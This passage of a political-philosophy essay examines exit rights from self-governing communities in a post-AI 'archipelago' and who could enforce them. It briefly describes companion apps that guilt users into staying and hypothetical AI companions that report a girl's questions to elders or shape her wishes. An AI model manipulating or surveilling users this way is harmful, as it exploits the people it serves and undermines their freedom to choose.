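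Repeated rounds of bargaining might work better, and Forethought has not ruled this out. Communities that trade with one another for decades can also punish those that never contribute. People who reason alike might treat their own choice as evidence of what the others will choose, and so have no reason to withhold their contributions. This would remove the need for a tax collector, but it depends on a disputed theory of rational choice.

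The conclusion also depends on what people want. Today many people seem to give a roughly fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If that continued, coordination would make moral goods cheaper, but people would not spend more on them. Even when coordination works, a majority may tax a minority for something the minority does not value, or for something bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

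Paying a community to stop a cruel practice creates two further problems. Other communities may start the same practice, or threaten to, to get paid. The money also goes to the wrongdoers instead of their victims. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it set aside £20 million for the slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved. A ban would avoid rewarding the wrongdoers, but it would require the global layer to overrule a community on its internal practices.

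### Can physical harm mark the limit?

A defender of the archipelago can reply that only physical harm to outsiders should count. Counting distress about other people's lives would bring back the arguments over bans that Alexander wanted to escape. The 100 communities could value ending a harmless religion at 3 each just as easily as ending torture, but a rule limited to physical harm would require them to leave the religion alone.

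Any list of harms reflects a judgment about which losses matter, and this rule is too narrow for several of the cases above. Fraud, data theft and an attack that wipes out a town's savings may cause no physical injury, yet every archipelago theorist would want some protection against them. Extending the rule to property would require communities to agree on who owns what, including in space, and extending it to psychological harm would reopen the dispute about persuasion.

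The rule against harming outsiders also fails to address what many critics object to. Someone who opposes the torture of digital minds is objecting on behalf of those minds, not asking for relief from her own distress. The rule leaves them unprotected simply because they run inside the community.

The defender could extend the rule to victims inside communities, as Kukathas's Union of Liberty does, but then somebody must decide who can be a victim. The online network and the town, which disagree about whether companions count morally, could both sincerely accept a ban on physical harm to persons without changing how they behave. The abortion dispute is similar, since many people on each side accept that killing innocent people is wrong.

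The problem remains even when it is uncertain whether a mind can suffer. Suppose a community runs a billion simple minds, each with an independent 1% chance of being able to suffer. The expected number of sufferers is ten million, which seems too many to ignore. But Bostrom and Shulman point out that many theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply that even very simple systems are conscious to some degree, though they think those theories or readings may be wrong. If any probability, however small, justified intervention, the global layer could regulate devices as simple as thermostats. Communities therefore need a common cut-off, and choosing one requires both a scientific judgment about minds and a moral judgment about how much risk of cruelty to accept.

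Communities that disagree about whether companions are persons might still reach a limited agreement not to build minds designed to show every sign of agony, if they would give up little by avoiding it. Such an agreement would not cover minds that suffer without showing it, and a community that profited from the practice might refuse to join. Whoever defined harm for everyone would also gain considerable power.

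### What remains for communities

A large part of moral life still passes all the tests, so communities could decide what adults worship, how they share work and leisure, what they teach about a good life and how much of their day they spend with machines. The town could keep its ban on companions for young children. The network could give its own companions a hearing before deletion, and the congregation could have a companion that speaks to adults from within its faith. An adult could take an unproven drug or have a device implanted to improve his memory, as long as he could still leave and the change did not endanger others.

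The division of new resources is the choice raised by advanced AI that is least suited to local settlement, because communities can decide how to use their shares but cannot each decide how large those shares are. The moral status of digital minds is partly local, since a community may treat them better than the common minimum requires. Attempts to influence people's beliefs are local when they stay among adults who can hear other views and leave, but become a common concern when they cross borders or make leaving unthinkable. Changes to human minds are the most local of the four, as long as adults make them for themselves. But someone who chooses to be altered so that they can never doubt their community also gives up the ability to want to leave it, and the exit test does not clearly settle whether their earlier consent is enough.

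## Does a right to leave protect the people inside?

Archipelago theories rely on the right to leave to protect people from their own community. How well it protects them depends on what they would lose by leaving. Suppose a member's life inside is worth V to her, her best alternative elsewhere is worth A, and the burden of leaving is C. She leaves when V falls below A − C.

If life outside is worth 55 to a member and she loses 25 by leaving, she goes only when life inside is worth less than 30. A community where her life is worth 60 could take away half of that, through longer hours or harsher rules, without losing her. If she lost only 5 by leaving, the community would have to keep her life inside worth at least 50. If she lost 60, the threshold would be −5, and the right to leave would protect her from very little.

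Leaders can keep a member by making life inside better or by making departure worse. Kukathas answered complaints about exit costs with an example, discussed by Baccarini and Perhat, of an employer who raises a worker's pay so that she will not quit. She then has more to lose by leaving, but nobody has wronged her. In the terms used here, the pay rise keeps her by increasing V, which makes her better off, whereas confiscating her savings would keep her by increasing C, with no benefit to her.

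Her decision to leave depends on how good she believes life outside would be. If the elders convince her that it is worth 35 instead of 55, she will stay as long as life inside is worth more than 10 to her, even though her exit cost has not changed.

Members also differ in how much they would lose by leaving. A husband who would lose 10 will leave if the value of his life inside falls below 45, while his wife, who would lose 40, will stay until hers falls below 15. If the same rules apply to everyone, the leaders have to satisfy the husband, and the wife benefits too, but leaders who can treat the two differently can give him good terms by making hers worse.

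Threatening to leave doesn't help people whom the leaders would be glad to lose. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (Ben-Porath 2010) describes the "lost boys" of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous sect in the American West. Some left by choice, but the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs, sent others away because polygamy required fewer young men than young women. A threat to leave would have given them no influence over him.

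### Okin and Green on unequal exits

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin made the best-known case that leaving a community is harder for women than for men. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she argued that in many traditional cultures girls get less schooling than boys, marry younger and learn from childhood that their purpose is to serve a family. They therefore reach adulthood with fewer means of leaving and less sense that they could. A mother may also have to leave her children behind. Okin added that women who cannot credibly threaten to leave tend to have less say at home.

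Okin thought exit mattered, but that a formal right to it was not enough without the state's help. She wanted the state to punish people who violate women's rights inside their groups. Bhikhu Parekh, in *A Varied Moral World*, objected that outsiders can mistake a choice for submission. Several Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands, for example, wore headscarves freely, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. This is a fair warning about judging individual women by their clothes, but it doesn't address Okin's point that schooling and early marriage limit a girl's options whatever she thinks of them.

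The legal philosopher Leslie Green called people in this position internal minorities, or minorities within a minority group, such as women, dissenters or gay members of a strict church. Liberals do not usually think a state may oppress its citizens as long as it lets them emigrate. In *Rights of Exit*, Green (1998) asks whether leaving a social group is so much less risky than leaving a country that group members need no other rights. A right to leave may well not be enough for someone who was born into a group and depends on it for work, friends and family.

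*An Organizational Coase Theorem* argues from the same comparison that constitutional limits on an organisation should become stricter as leaving becomes harder for its members. A chess club can do without a bill of rights because an unhappy player can easily find another club. A community that owns its members' homes and runs their schools is more like a state, so it needs stricter limits.

### Barry, Hofer and the price of leaving

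Leaving a community always involves some loss, so a theory of exit has to separate the costs a community may impose from those it may not. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the philosopher Brian Barry distinguished three kinds of cost. Intrinsic costs are losses of things only the group can provide, such as a church's sacraments. Associative costs arise when other people use their own freedom, for instance by no longer inviting the leaver to dinner. The state cannot remove either kind without forcing people to worship or socialise with the leaver. External costs are the rest, such as losing a job because one has left a church, and Barry thought the state could act against them when they make leaving too hard.

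In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada considered how much a community can make people give up when they leave. The Hutterites are a Christian group who live in farming colonies and own everything in common. A colony in Manitoba expelled members who had joined another church. They sued for a share of the property they had helped build, but under the colony's rules a person who left took nothing. The court sided with the colony, out of respect for its religious autonomy. Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that people who would lose everything by changing it hardly have that freedom.

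The colony also had a serious argument. Its members shared their property because their faith required it, and they had agreed that nobody owned a separate part. If a colony of 100 people had land and machinery worth $10 million, and each person who left could take $100,000, a few departures might force it to sell land at the expense of those who stayed.

The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev proposed a compromise in which Hutterites would set aside enough money to give each person who leaves a few thousand dollars. Ben-Porath prefers a public fund, because the colony is already losing a member and the wider society is the one that so highly values being able to leave. Public money would make leaving less costly without touching the colony's property, but a few thousand dollars is little compensation for decades of work.

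### Does staying show consent?

According to Weinstock (2005) in *Beyond exit rights*, many defenders of exit want the state to infer that if a woman stays despite harsh treatment, and nothing objective stops her from leaving, she values membership more, all things considered, than an end to that treatment.

A member whose life inside is worth 31 will stay even though she could have a life worth 55 elsewhere, because she would lose 25 by leaving and end up with only 30. She prefers to stay, all things considered, just as a man being robbed prefers handing over his wallet to being shot. Her choice is good evidence that she accepts the community's treatment only if she would lose little by leaving.

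Kukathas accepted much of the description. In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (Kukathas, 2001), he agreed with Okin that toleration and feminism are in tension. His fuller reply, *Exit, freedom, and gender* (Kukathas, 2012), opens with a letter by the Javanese noblewoman Raden Adjeng Kartini. She wrote in 1899 that she could shake off the old traditions, but not her love for the parents to whom she owed everything. In Barry's terms, most of that cost is intrinsic. No government could remove it, and it would disappear only if people had no attachment to those they left.

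*El “Derecho de Salida” por razones culturales y las mujeres indígenas* (Villavicencio Miranda, Valenzuela Oyaneder and colleagues, 2018) summarises Kukathas's view. He held that worse treatment gives people a stronger incentive to leave. He thought a liberal state should make room for dissenters but should not try to give its citizens any particular upbringing, even to counter indoctrination. In his view, members who want their group to change should work for change from within. He conceded that this would not satisfy everyone, but thought no other proposal would either.

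The claim about incentives is true if the community stays equally hard to leave. But a community can treat people very badly for long only if leaving is very hard or they don't know of anything better, so the worst treatment is likely to occur where people are least able to respond to it.

Villavicencio Miranda and colleagues also doubt that indigenous women should have to choose between their culture and their rights. They would combine a right to leave with more democratic debate inside groups and legal scholar Ayelet Shachar's scheme for dividing authority between group and state. For example, a religious court might decide who is married, while a civil court divides property after a divorce. A woman could then escape an unfair rule without leaving her community.

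### What a person needs before she can leave

*Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (Fagan, 2006) distinguishes three ways a culture can constrain its members. A culture can forbid an action, punish it with something like banishment, or shape a person's identity so deeply that acting otherwise would mean becoming somebody else. Defenders of a right of exit usually have the first two in mind.

Fagan illustrates the third with Sawitri Saharso's research on abused wives in Hindustani communities in the Netherlands. Dutch law let them divorce like anyone else. But they had grown up believing that a wife must obey her husband, they expected to lose their standing as mature women if they left him, and their parents often would not take them back because of the shame. Fagan argues that the same legal right is worth far less to some people than to others. He does not claim that culture determines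 everyone's identity, and he accepts that some women leave.

Kukathas wrote that "a person's preferences have no bearing on whether or not he is free". Fagan (2018), in *The challenge of cultural diversity*, replies that to use the right of exit, people must be able to see themselves as agents, have some sense of their own moral worth and be able to imagine a different life. This is plausible, but it would be dangerous as a legal test. If officials could disregard a woman's wish to stay because she cannot imagine anything else, they could do the same to almost any religious woman who wants to stay.

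Baccarini and Perhat try to avoid that danger by asking what a person is able to do, without judging what she chooses. They start from Kukathas's Fatima, a village wife and mother who, like his fisherman, has accepted her life and whom he counts as free even if she doesn't know that she could leave. They then add two cases of their own:

- **Meliha** lives much as Fatima does but hates it, and thinks her community's treatment of women outrageous. Nobody forbids her to go, but she has never heard of anywhere better. Even if she had, she might not survive the journey, and her upbringing has left her without the skills to manage outside.
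- **Meghan** is a judge who convicts a defendant according to her honest judgment, after an intelligence agency has hidden some of the evidence from her. She feels no conflict, but the verdict reflects the agency's conscience more than her own.

Meliha's case shows that the absence of force is not enough. Meghan's case casts doubt on Fatima's too, because a person may be content based on facts that somebody selected for her. Baccarini and Perhat conclude that people need honest information about the alternatives and their own situation, the ability to assess it, and a decent life available elsewhere. Someone who has all this may still choose to live as Fatima does, and the state should then accept her choice.

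Kukathas objected that the majority in a community have consciences too, and may sincerely believe that teaching children to judge for themselves is wrong. Baccarini and Perhat answer that this is a claim to decide how other people should live according to *their* consciences. They ask why, if conscience justified this, it would not also justify the majority in stopping people at the border or invading neighbours they consider sinful.

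### Otsuka's islands

The philosopher Michael Otsuka, in a passage quoted in *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (Bertram, 2004), described an archipelago in which staying would come much closer to showing consent. It has more good islands than anyone needs, travel between them is quick and cheap, and anybody who dislikes every existing society can settle an empty island alone. In the comments under Bertram's essay, Otsuka adds that people who leave are fully compensated for what they lose, including their social ties. In effect, C is zero, so a woman whose best alternative is worth 55 leaves as soon as life inside is worth less than that.

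Otsuka would accept very unequal societies under these conditions. The owner of an island could recreate the court of Versailles there and invite people to draw lots for the parts of duke and peasant. Those who entered the lottery freely would have to accept the result. Theocracies could also be legitimate, but they would have to educate children well enough that they could choose between societies and live decently if they left.

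Bertram doubts that consent can bind a person for life. On Otsuka's view, a theocracy could lawfully punish a man for apostasy if he helped to found it when young and lost his faith years later. Real legal systems let people out of ruinous debts and bad marriages. Otsuka replies that such laws protect the poor and powerless, and that equals who meet a high enough standard of consent should be able to enter even a permanent marriage. Teenagers in love would probably not meet that standard. When a reader asked how anyone could measure this, Otsuka suggested that a machine might do it in the future.

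Baccarini and Perhat raise a more practical objection. An education that lets children leave also threatens a strict community's survival, as Otsuka admits, so its leaders will have reasons of conscience to stop providing it. Otsuka's islands would need an outside power to enforce their duties, and would then look much like an ordinary liberal state that tolerates a wide range of communities.

### Children and the *Yoder* case

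Most children cannot leave, and whether they can leave as adults depends on decisions others make for them. Kukathas admitted that his theory leaves children "at the mercy of their groups", even where a group practises genital mutilation. This is the weakest part of his theory, because a child's consent or failure to leave cannot justify injuring her irreversibly.

Schooling is a less extreme case. Wisconsin required children to attend school until sixteen, but some parents from the Amish, a Christian group that limits its use of modern technology, took theirs out after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court exempted them. It accepted that high school would threaten the Amish way of life and that children learned useful work on the farm. It also saw no evidence that people who left the Amish would be unable to support themselves. Justice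 Douglas dissented in part, because only one of the children had testified about her wishes. He thought a child who might want to be a pianist or an astronaut should have a say before her parents closed off those careers.

Scholars estimate that roughly 85% of Amish children join the church as adults. They decide when leaving is easiest, since the church generally shuns people who leave after baptism but not those who never join. The figure is good evidence that many Amish want the life they have. But by the time they decide, they have spent several years out of school and nearly everyone they know is Amish, so the figure may also reflect how few alternatives they can picture.

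Evidence on how people fare after leaving is patchier. Ben-Porath reports that many of the lost boys who chose to leave experienced unemployment, substance abuse and isolation, and suggests that boys who saw this may have been less willing to follow. This case probably makes leaving look worse than it usually is, because the sect cut most ties with those who left. Researchers also find people in distress more easily than people who have settled into ordinary jobs.

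### How AI could change the exit cost

AI could make leaving much easier. Ben-Porath writes that entering another society can require a new language, new skills and new social ties. A translation system could help with the language from the day a person arrives, and an AI tutor could teach much of what a school left out. A private AI adviser could tell Meliha where she might live and how to get there. If this cut what Meliha would lose by leaving from 25 to 10, her community would have to keep her life above 45 instead of 30 to stop her from going, and even those who never left would benefit.

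Tiebout's model assumes that people don't depend on local jobs for their income. Income from machines would make that true only if people kept it when they moved. If each community owned its machines and paid a dividend only to residents, everyone would be in the position of the Hutterites in *Hofer*, and anyone who left would lose their whole livelihood.

The same systems could help leaders keep people from leaving. A companion that reports to parents or elders might detect that a girl is asking about other towns long before she plans to leave. If leaders could estimate how hard it would be for each member to leave, they could also treat each one just well enough to keep her. In the earlier example of the husband and wife, no common rule would then protect the wife.

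A 2025 study gives some idea of how AI might shape beliefs about the outside world. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Additional training made some models up to about 50% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion most also tended to make the models less accurate. Those participants had short conversations and then went back to a society full of other opinions, whereas a child who has talked to the congregation's companion every day since she was three would have heard far fewer other opinions.

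Persuasion can also weaken a community's hold on its members. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed became about a fifth less confident in it on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. An AI could do the same for someone whose elders taught her that everyone outside is dangerous, if she could reach one that the elders did not control.

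In another 2025 study, Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the companion tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies could make people continue the conversation for much longer, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Staying for a few more messages is very different from staying in a congregation. But one of the six apps did not use these tactics, which suggests that designers choose whether to include them and that a community could make that choice too.

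Lowering the exit cost does not protect a girl whose AI companion has taught her to want only the life her community offers. By her own standards that life is highly valuable, so she would stay even if the exit cost were zero.

### What a usable right would require

A usable right of exit would have at least four requirements. Each requirement has a lighter and a heavier version, whoever enforces it.

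| Requirement | Lighter version | Heavier version | What communities lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of alternatives | A private way for members to reach outside information and advice | Compulsory classes about other communities | Control over what adults can find out, or over what children learn |
| Education | Basic skills and a widely spoken language, with courses for adults who leave | Schooling that teaches children to question their community's beliefs | Some school time, or the ability to pass on a faith without question |
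| Portable assets | Leavers keep their records and belongings, and receive a public grant | Leavers take a share of common property | Very little, or the ability to own everything in common |
| A place that admits the leaver | A public city with housing and work | A duty on every community to take newcomers | Very little, or the right to choose their own members |

Ben-Porath mostly favours the lighter versions. She thinks the state should enforce ordinary laws against abuse, then focus on "entrance paths" for people who leave, much as it might for immigrants. Colleges could work with groups of former members, and the law could let a homeless sixteen-year-old sign her own lease and see a doctor. Wisconsin could have exempted the Amish and paid for adult education for members who later wanted to leave.

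Under the proposal, what people are owed depends on their reason for leaving. Ben-Porath describes Franky, a teenager who lost his faith in Jeffs's teachings and left the sect. He was owed help once he had left, but could not demand that the sect prepare him to leave. Teresa, a mother at seventeen whose baby's father was apparently a relative twice her age, was owed protection while she was still in the sect. Heavier intervention can go wrong even in such cases. When Texas removed 439 children and young women from the sect's ranch, some of the women had said that they wanted to stay.

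But help that begins after departure cannot reach someone who has never thought of leaving. Ben-Porath directs this help at adults and older teenagers, partly to avoid a fight over parents' rights, and by that age a companion may have spent fifteen years shaping what they want. To protect the girl in the congregation, someone would have to let her hear from another source while she was still a child. A private hour a week with an AI tutor her elders did not choose could be enough, but they would see even that as an intrusion.

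Guaranteeing leavers admission elsewhere would burden the communities they might join more than the one they leave. Kukathas said the most important condition of a real freedom to exit is a wider society that is open to leavers. A former Hutterite can move to Winnipeg today, but if every community in an archipelago chose its members, a leaver might have nowhere to go. The archipelago would therefore need somewhere like UniGov's capital, which admits everybody. Its residents would have to give up the power to choose their neighbours so that people in the other communities could keep it.

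## Who can enforce exit against self-governing communities?

A community may refuse to let a member leave even if she knows where she wants to go, has savings and has a town willing to admit her. Someone then has to make the community release her, but it is hard to give anyone that power without taking away much of the self-government an archipelago is meant to protect.

### The paradox

The difficulty takes the form of a short argument:

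1. An exit right must hold against every community, including the strongest.
2. Some power must therefore be able to overrule any community that holds a member back.
3. No community may leave that power's reach, because a community that wanted to trap its members would do so first.
4. The communities are therefore not sovereign, and the power above them needs a check of its own.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls the power to enforce exit rights a "non-exitable enforcement layer". In some other hopeful visions, the survey notes, AI secures cooperation by making everyone so rich that fighting is no longer worthwhile. Liberal pluralism can't rely on this, because a community that believes leaving damns people has a reason to hold them however rich it becomes. The survey suggests that the problem probably isn't fatal, since classical liberals have always relied on a state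 that can overrule everyone within its borders. But people who distrust one state can move to another, which would be impossible if a single enforcer covered the world.

Kukathas avoided the paradox by dropping the demand that the right of exit hold everywhere. Even for someone who keeps that demand, the argument has a gap, because every community could answer to some power without a single power standing above them all. For example, among three equally strong communities, any two can overrule the third without a permanent body ruling all three.

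A community can be overruled on one point and still govern itself. A congregation that isn't allowed to stop members from leaving can still decide what to teach and how to worship. It loses much more of its self-government if the enforcer has to search homes and read messages to find out whether anyone wants to leave.

### A central enforcer

Alexander accepted the argument's conclusion and gave UniGov an army. Federal countries protect exit in a similar way on a smaller scale. Nevada once charged a dollar to everyone who left the state by railway or stagecoach. In *Crandall v. Nevada* (1868), the US Supreme Court struck down the tax, reasoning that a state able to charge a dollar could also charge a thousand.

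The same court did less to protect the freedom of black farm workers in the South to leave. Georgia charged agents $500 a year per county to recruit workers for jobs in other states, which made those jobs harder to find. In *Williams v. Fears* (1900), the court upheld the fee. Fifty years earlier, the federal government had actively prevented departure through the Fugitive Slave Act, which made its officials send back people who had escaped slavery.

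An archipelago might find it hard to supervise a power that enforces exit. If the communities elect the supervisors and most communities have members they don't want to lose, they may choose an enforcer that rarely acts. If a few communities dominate, they could use trapped members as an excuse to break up their rivals. The enforcer's powers might also grow slowly without anyone intending it.

### Communities that enforce exit on one another

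*Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) examines when the members of a federation will keep its rules out of self-interest. A strong central government may overwhelm the member states, while a weak one may let them enjoy common benefits without contributing. Guarding against either danger tends to make the other worse.

Their simplest model has no centre. Every year each state decides whether to pay 1 towards a common good that benefits all states equally. If any state fails to pay, the others stop paying permanently. Suppose each unit spent produces total benefits worth 1.2, and states value next year's benefits at 80% of this year's. Six states can then sustain cooperation, but seven cannot, because a state in a larger group loses less of its own benefit when it keeps its money. If states value next year's benefits at only 75%, the limit falls to three. Enforcing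 the right to exit is a common good of this kind for communities that care about trapped people.

Even communities willing to enforce exit have to act together. Suppose the congregation has stopped letting members leave, and its only trading partners are the town and the online network. Each partner loses 2 by cutting off trade. If both do, the congregation gives in, which each of them values at 5. If only one does, the congregation trades with the other and still doesn't let members leave.

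| | Town cuts off trade | Town keeps trading |
|---|---|---|
| Network cuts off trade | 3 for each | Network −2, town 0 |
| Network keeps trading | Network 0, town −2 | 0 for each |

Each partner wants to join a boycott if the other will, but not alone. The network gains on average from joining only if the town is more than 40% likely to take part. If a boycott needed ten communities and each decided independently, each of the other nine would have to be about 90% likely to join for the network to gain on average.

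de Figueiredo and Weingast argue that a constitution can solve coordination problems by stating in advance what counts as a violation. They had violations by the centre in mind, but the same device could work between communities. A rule might say that any community loses its trade if it holds an adult for more than three days after she asks to leave. The town and the network would then know when to act, provided they agreed on the facts. The elders will probably say that she never asked.

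The European Union's members have a power of this kind, though it protects the Union's values in general rather than exit. They can suspend a government's voting rights for seriously and persistently breaching those values, but only if all the other governments first agree that the breach occurred. The European Commission started the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament did so against Hungary in 2018. Each government promised to veto any finding against the other. Communities that trap their members could make the same bargain. Expelling these communities from the archipelago would be a poor alternative, because it would put the trapped people further out of reach.

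When a group is too large for its members to enforce cooperation on each other, de Figueiredo and Weingast add a centre that collects contributions, fines cheats and provides the common good. The states limit how much the centre keeps by threatening to leave. If each unit of common spending is worth 2 to the states, and everyone values next year at 90% of this year, the states leave when the centre returns less than 0.5 of each unit it collects. If they demand more than 0.9, the centre does better by seizing everything at once. Any share between 0.5 and 0.9 can last, and a constitution helps the states insist on 0.9.

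If a state must pay the centre 3 to leave, the range falls to between 0.35 and 0.63. The states that would find it hardest to leave get the worst terms. Yet a centre strong enough to defend everyone can usually also make leaving expensive. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* applies the model to Russia and suggests that an overly strong centre can take so much that states no longer benefit from taking part.

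This model limits the central authority's power by letting member states secede. In an archipelago, a community that stops its people from leaving would have the most reason to secede.

### Benefits that depend on free departure

In August 1972 the Soviet government began charging emigrants for their higher education, in some cases the equivalent of tens of thousands of dollars. The charge mainly affected Jews who wanted to go to Israel or the United States. Congress responded with the Jackson–Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974. The amendment withheld normal tariffs, government credits and trade agreements from communist countries that denied their citizens the right to emigrate or charged them more than a nominal sum for it (Pregelj, 2005, *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*). The president could waive these conditions for a year at a time if a country gave assurances about its emigration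 practices.

No American official needed authority over a Soviet passport office. The Soviet government could let people go or do without the benefits.

The Soviet Union dropped the education charge while Congress was still debating. Pregelj dates this to late 1972. *Jackson-Vanik*, by Korey, who took part in the campaign for the amendment, dates it to March 1973. A larger bargain failed. In October 1974 Senator Henry Jackson announced an understanding that at least 60,000 people a year could leave, but the Soviet foreign minister privately denied giving any assurances. In December Congress limited new credits to the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years. According to *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion. They repudiated the trade agreement, and Korey blames the credit limit more than the emigration terms.

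The figures below come from Korey and from Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*.

| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–73 | Almost 35,000 a year | Congress was debating the amendment |
| 1975 | 13,221 | The amendment was law, and the trade agreement had collapsed |
| 1979 | 51,000 | Moscow wanted the Senate to approve an arms treaty |
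| 1986 | Fewest since the 1960s | Relations were poor after the invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1990 | 213,000 | Mikhail Gorbachev had promised free emigration |

Supporters of the amendment point out that emigration rose when Moscow wanted something from Washington. The Carnegie Council replies that the Soviet government at first cut exit visas, and credits Gorbachev with the later easing. The United States did not waive the conditions for the Soviet Union until 29 December 1990, after nearly all of that year's emigrants had left. This timing is consistent with the Soviet government letting people leave either to earn the waiver or for its own reasons.

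Romania offers clearer evidence because it already had the benefits and could lose them. In November 1982 it imposed its own education charge on emigrants. In March 1983 President Reagan said he would end Romania's trade status on 30 June if the charge was still in force (Reagan Library, 1983). Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Rumania to Drop Emigration Tax* reports that the Romanian foreign minister then told American officials that his government would drop the charge. Romania kept its status until 1988, when it gave up the benefits as American criticism of its human rights record grew. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Romania Won't Seek MFN Status but Says Emigration to Continue* reports that it still promised to let people leave to join their families.

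A government can therefore escape this kind of pressure by deciding that the benefits are not worth the conditions. The government offering the benefits may also be reluctant to withdraw them. Pregelj found that, as of 2005, every attempt in Congress to block a waiver's renewal had failed. Members had tried to block the renewal of China's waiver over trade deficits and weapons sales as well as human rights, so they were using a rule about emigration to pursue other disputes.

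The European Union turned to financial penalties after its members' vetoes had blocked stronger measures. In December 2022 its governments suspended about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds over corruption and the rule of law, which they could do without unanimity. They also barred new EU grants to universities that Hungary had placed under public-interest trusts, so many students lost access to the Erasmus programme for studying abroad. Penalizing the government therefore made it harder for some young Hungarians to leave, even temporarily. An archipelago that wanted to protect exit would need to exempt scholarships, travel and help for people who leave from any sanctions.

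### Asylum

Other communities can also help by taking people in. East Germany had forbidden most of its citizens to leave, and Hungary had agreed to stop them from crossing its territory to the West. On 11 September 1989, Hungary set that agreement aside and opened its border with Austria. Tens of thousands of East Germans crossed it and went on to West Germany, which treated them as its own citizens. Their departure encouraged those who stayed to protest, and East Germany opened the Berlin Wall in November.

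East Germans could leave without anyone overruling their government on its own soil, but it helped that a neighbour opened a route and that a rich German-speaking country had promised to admit everyone who arrived. Most people who want to leave a closed country have neither advantage. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Jackson cited in support of his amendment, gives everyone the right to leave any country but no general right to enter another. When Soviet emigration surged in 1989, the United States limited the number of Soviet refugees it would accept, and most Jewish emigrants went to Israel.

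Asylum is also most useful to people who can reach a border. It would help the father in the congregation more than his daughter, who would need an adult to take her there.

### Exit built into infrastructure

*Dominions* proposes to make trapping people technically impossible. Anyone could create a virtual jurisdiction, called a Dominion, and write its rules. Others could enter only by invitation and after agreeing to the rules, and they could leave at any time. A Dominion could expel people who broke its rules but could not fine or otherwise punish them.

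All the Dominions would run on shared infrastructure, which would check consent and carry out departures and expulsions regardless of anyone's values. It would also store each member's identity, property and reputation, which would belong to her, so a Dominion's operator could not keep them when she left. The Dominions would be isolated so that one could not attack another, much as an operating system stops one program from writing to another's memory.

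This would prevent the online network from delaying a family's departure or keeping the family's records. But the infrastructure cannot free someone whose relatives hold her password. *Dominions* also accepts that people would still depend on bodies, energy and material goods, so even a woman who could leave every Dominion instantly might still be locked in a house.

*Dominions* also claims that no admissible alternative is better for anyone without being worse for someone else. It admits only designs that avoid coercing people into outcomes, which excludes compulsory contributions. Yet people who want public goods might do better under a design that made everyone contribute, and *Dominions* acknowledges that its proposal does not try to provide such goods.

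The people who maintain a community's infrastructure would be new enforcers of exit. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as software on Ethereum, and drained about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency. The code allowed the withdrawals, but Ethereum's developers proposed rewriting the record to return the money, and most users adopted the change. A minority kept the old record and continued it as Ethereum Classic.

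That split is encouraging in one respect, because people who rejected the decision could leave the infrastructure and take a copy of it with them. But power stations and data centres can't be copied the way a ledger can. If they have a single owner, people who disagree with that owner may have nowhere to run their version.

### When a whole community leaves

When a community secedes, its members can lose some of their own freedom to leave. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets any member state withdraw in accordance with its own constitution. In Britain's 2016 referendum, 52% of voters chose to leave the EU. When Brexit took full effect at the end of 2020, British citizens without an EU nationality lost their general right to live and work in any EU country except Ireland. They included most of the 16 million people who had voted to remain.

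A separate agreement protected the right of people who had already moved to stay, but not all their other rights. One British woman who had lived in France since 1984 could not vote in the referendum because Britain then denied the vote to citizens who had been abroad for more than fifteen years. When Britain left the Union, she also lost her vote in French local elections, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this loss was automatic.

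When Britain left the EU, its citizens lost the EU's guarantee that they could live in other member states, but they could still leave Britain. A community that seceded from the body enforcing its members' right to exit could do something worse, because the next day it could bar them from leaving at all.

The archipelago could require a waiting period before a community secedes, during which any member could leave with her property. This would protect adults who already knew they wanted to leave, but not small children or anyone born later. A treaty could promise them the same right, though someone would have to enforce it. Banning secession would protect them better, but communities could then no longer threaten to leave an abusive central authority.

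A middle option might be to have several enforcers and require each community to have one, while letting it switch between them. Communities that wanted to stop members from leaving would look for the most lenient enforcer, much as shipowners can register their vessels in countries with undemanding rules. All the enforcers would therefore need a common minimum standard, and someone would have to uphold it.

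### Enforcement by AI

AI would make violations easier to detect. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, a centre prevents cheating only if the fine times the chance of detection exceeds the gain from cheating. If a community gains 1 by stopping someone from leaving and the centre detects one case in twenty, the fine must be more than 20. If the centre detects half the cases, a fine above 2 is enough. Better monitoring could therefore make harsh penalties unnecessary.

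The monitoring could be limited to giving every adult a private channel to an AI outside the community that only records and verifies requests to leave. Reading everyone's messages for signs of unhappiness would find more trapped people, but it would also give the enforcer detailed information about every dissident in the archipelago.

Control of the system would then be worth fighting for. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces did not fire on some 70,000 demonstrators. An enforcer that used AI for surveillance, administration and force would depend much less on people who might refuse.

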